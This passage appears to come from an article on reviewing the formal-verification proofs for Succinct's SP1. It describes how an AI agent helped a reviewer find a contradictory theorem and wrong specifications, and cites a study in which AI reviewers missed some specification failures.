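The review of SP1 went better. Succinct had published its proofs, so outsiders could compare them with the announcement. After the bug in the jump instruction was discovered, a reviewer, Alex Hicks, had an AI agent list every theorem with its assumptions and judge whether the assumptions were reasonable. This exposed the contradictory theorem and the wrong specifications, which Gunton believes people would have missed by only reading through the assumptions. But Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which AI reviewers overlooked a quarter of the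 failures in AI-written specifications. Someone also still has to check a published claim, and Succinct's had been public for seven months when Gunton's corrections appeared.
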